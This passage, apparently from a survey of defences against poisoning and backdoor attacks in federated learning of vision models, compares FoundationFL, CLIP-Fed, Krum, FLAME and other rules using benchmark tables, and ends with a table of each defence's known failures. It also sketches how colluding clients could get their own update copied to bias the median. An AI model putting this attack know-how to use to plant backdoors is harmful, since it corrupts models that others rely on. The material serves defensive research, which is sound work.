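Horus's setting differs from that of a fine-tuned vision transformer, where clients usually apply LoRA to the query and value matrices of all twelve blocks, not to the first and last layers. At rank 2 there are only two singular values, so both of Horus's quantities depend only on their ratio. If the federation freezes A to make averaging exact, every client has the same A and the score cannot distinguish them. Horus's clients also had separately trained networks instead of a common pretrained backbone, which may affect how stable A is. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test backdoors.

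### Adding synthetic updates

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the median and trimmed mean are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. In their method, FoundationFL, the server takes the largest and smallest value of each parameter among all clients to form two extreme updates. It selects the client whose update is farthest from the nearer of these extremes, adds copies of that update (50 copies for 100 clients), and applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set.

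In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives results for a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With plain averaging and no attack, its error rate was 22%. The untargeted attack was designed to defeat the median and trimmed mean.

| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, untargeted attack | Backdoor success, scaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 25% | 79% | 96% |
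| Trimmed mean with copies | 22% | 25% | 2% |
| Median | 25% | 84% | 96% |
| Median with copies | 23% | 24% | 2% |

The copies also helped on very uneven data. When each client had only four of the ten digits, the error rate under the untargeted attack was 58% with the median alone and 11% with the median plus copies. On the ordinary digits task, the method still worked when 45% of clients were malicious. At 50%, the error rate under one attack rose to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

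These are large improvements for such a simple change, but they depend on the server copying an honest client's update. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two colluding clients send 5.0 and 9.0. The extremes are 0.9 and 9.0, and the value farthest from both is 5.0. If the server adds two copies of 5.0, the median rises from 1.1 to 5.0. With 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 50 added copies, the median would still fall within the honest range. The trimmed mean would do worse, because it discards only 20 values at each end, and 50 of the remaining 110 could come from the attacker.

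None of the twelve attacks that Fang and colleagues tested targets this selection step. They assume that the attacker cannot access the synthetic updates, but they also assume that the attacker knows the rule and the clients' updates, which is enough to work out which update the server will copy. Their proof of convergence does not rule out such an attack, because it assumes that the server creates the synthetic updates from clean data. The question in the paper's title therefore remains open. Existing rules may be sufficient against existing attacks on small networks, but not necessarily against an attacker who knows how the selection step works.

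### Repairing the shared model with CLIP

A server can also accept that some malicious updates will get through and clean the model afterwards. The partial LoRA reset does this by speeding up forgetting. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIP-Fed, which uses CLIP as a teacher.

Before training, the server has a generative model produce labelled images from descriptions such as a frog partly hidden by leaves. It adds noise in the range of frequencies that a visible trigger affects most. In each round, the server groups the clients' updates, keeps a group containing at least half of the clients, and averages it. It then trains the averaged model on the generated images in two ways. It moves the model's features towards CLIP's features for the same class, and it trains the model's answers with the loss

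$$\ell_{\text{label}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{CLIP}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, weighted by β, penalizes differences between CLIP's class probabilities and the model's. CLIP has not learned the clients' backdoor, so training the model to match CLIP's probabilities should weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

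The table gives clean accuracy and attack success for a fixed patch trigger, with 100 clients and uneven data. FedCPA compares clients by their most important parameters.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 78.9% | 96.1% | 43.1% | 97.1% |
| FoolsGold | 72.7% | 83.9% | 37.5% | 88.8% |
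| FLTrust | 73.5% | 84.8% | 36.1% | 48.5% |
| FLAME | 70.8% | 3.6% | 45.1% | 38.0% |
| FedCPA | 78.7% | 38.4% | 47.7% | 1.2% |
| CLIP-Fed | 81.5% | 2.8% | 45.5% | 0.4% |

CLIP-Fed's advantage was clearer with more attackers. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, raising the share of malicious clients from 20% to 40% increased the attack success rate only from 4.5% to 4.9% under CLIP-Fed, but from 5.2% to 10.6% under FLAME and from 5.5% to 96.5% under FedCPA.

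Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed with each of its two repair steps removed in turn. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 6.3% without the feature step and 7.4% without the step that imitates CLIP's answers, compared with 2.6% for the full method in that test. They did not test the filter alone or the repair alone. Some of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the much larger teacher, which would help even without an attack.

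The shared model was a ResNet-18, and the only vision transformer was CLIP's image encoder on the server. If clients were instead fine-tuning CLIP with LoRA, the server could recover the teacher by switching off the LoRA matrices. But training the shared model to imitate untuned CLIP could undo what the clients had learned. In the satellite-image study by Lösche and colleagues, untuned CLIP did far worse than the LoRA version, so it would make a poor teacher. A hospital federation would also need a generator that produces realistic scans. A backdoor in the teacher could also pass to the shared model.

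The repair step works on the averaged model, so a server that gave up the filter could combine the repair step with secure aggregation. Gai and colleagues did not test it against attacks such as A3FL, so it is unknown whether it would remove triggers optimized to resemble the target class.

### Rankings under common conditions

Most defence papers choose their own attacks and settings. BackFed tests many defences under the same conditions, and their ranking depends heavily on whether the attack is repeated or one-off. The table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10 malicious clients among 100 and ten clients drawn per round. In the repeated attacks, which run for 300 rounds, malicious clients attack whenever the server selects them. In the one-off attack, they upload scaled-up updates in a single round.

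| Rule | Repeated, fixed trigger | One-off, fixed trigger | Repeated, A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 98.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 31.9% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Krum was the best rule in the table against the repeated attacks and one of the worst against the one-off attack. The trimmed mean did the opposite. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's weakness to scaled updates being far from the honest ones but close to one another. The weakness is not general, since Krum kept the one-off attack's success rate to 0.6% on handwritten characters. IBA, in which a trained network generates the trigger, had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 against Krum and most of the other aggregation rules.

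The trimmed mean's result against the repeated attack looks worse than no defence, but the backdoor faded faster. Its success rate stayed above 50% for 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 under plain averaging. BackFed found the same trade-off when the server scaled down its averaged updates, so different scaling factors might explain some of the gap between the trimmed mean and plain averaging.

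FLAME's performance depends heavily on the test conditions. With FLAME in place, the backdoor worked on 3.6% of triggered images in the test by Gai and colleagues and 84.2% in BackFed, although both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. In BackFed, only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME flagged in rounds with attackers were malicious. Random flagging would have done better, because about 15% of all updates in those rounds were malicious. One likely reason is that BackFed's attackers poisoned less than a third of each batch, which made their updates look more like honest ones. FLAME also had only ten updates per round to group.

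Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10, where 83% of the updates it flagged were malicious, but on handwritten characters 26% were. Both tests gave the server the expected number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

*SoK* covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, data and training method. It recommends Krum and Multi-Krum against data poisoning and FLAME against model poisoning. In its results, the choice depends on the attacker's aim. Averaged over all settings on digits, Krum reduced the success rate of data poisoning from 76.7% to 29.1%. Under untargeted attacks, though, it was less accurate than plain averaging (58.4% against 62.4%). *SoK* also finds almost no robust defence for uneven data, a weakness on which the two benchmarks agree more than they do on which rule is best.

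Neither benchmark includes a pretrained vision transformer. *SoK* uses two convolutional networks, LeNet-5 and ResNet-18. BackFed uses the same two for images, and its only transformer is ALBERT, a small language model. Studies of particular attacks give more direct evidence. Vuillod and colleagues' backdoors got past norm clipping on ViT-B/16, and ShadowFPT succeeded against all nine rules tested on CLIP prompts. SABRE-FL's detector and FLAME both worked fairly well against an earlier prompt attack. The benchmark rankings alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing a rule for a federated vision transformer.

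### The defences compared

| Defence | What the server must see | Main target | Vision transformer tests discussed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | The length of each update | Scaled-up updates | ViT-B/16 | Small pushes add up over many rounds |
| Median, trimmed mean | Every update | Untargeted poisoning | Trimmed mean on a small custom model | Bias within the honest range |
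| Krum | Every update | Untargeted poisoning | CLIP prompts | ShadowFPT, and some one-off attacks with scaled updates |
| FoolsGold | Every update, over many rounds | Groups of near-identical clients | None | A lone attacker, and honest clients with similar data |
| FLTrust | Every update, plus clean images of its own | Untargeted poisoning | None | 85% backdoor success in one CIFAR-10 test |
| FLAME | Every update | Backdoors | CLIP prompts | Excluded 39% of updates in rounds without an attack |
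| Horus | LoRA matrices from two layers | Untargeted poisoning | None | By its formulas, cannot detect a reversed sign in A |
| Synthetic updates | Every update | Untargeted poisoning and backdoors | None | Half of clients malicious; possibly colluders who get their own update copied |
| CLIP-Fed | Every update, plus generated images | Backdoors | CLIP as teacher only | Depends on how well CLIP knows the task |
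| SABRE-FL | Every prompt, plus embeddings of clients' images | Backdoors in prompts | CLIP prompts | Clients can send embeddings of clean images only |
| Partial LoRA reset | The shared matrices only | Backdoors left by past attackers | ViT-B/16 | Attackers who stay can retrain the backdoor |
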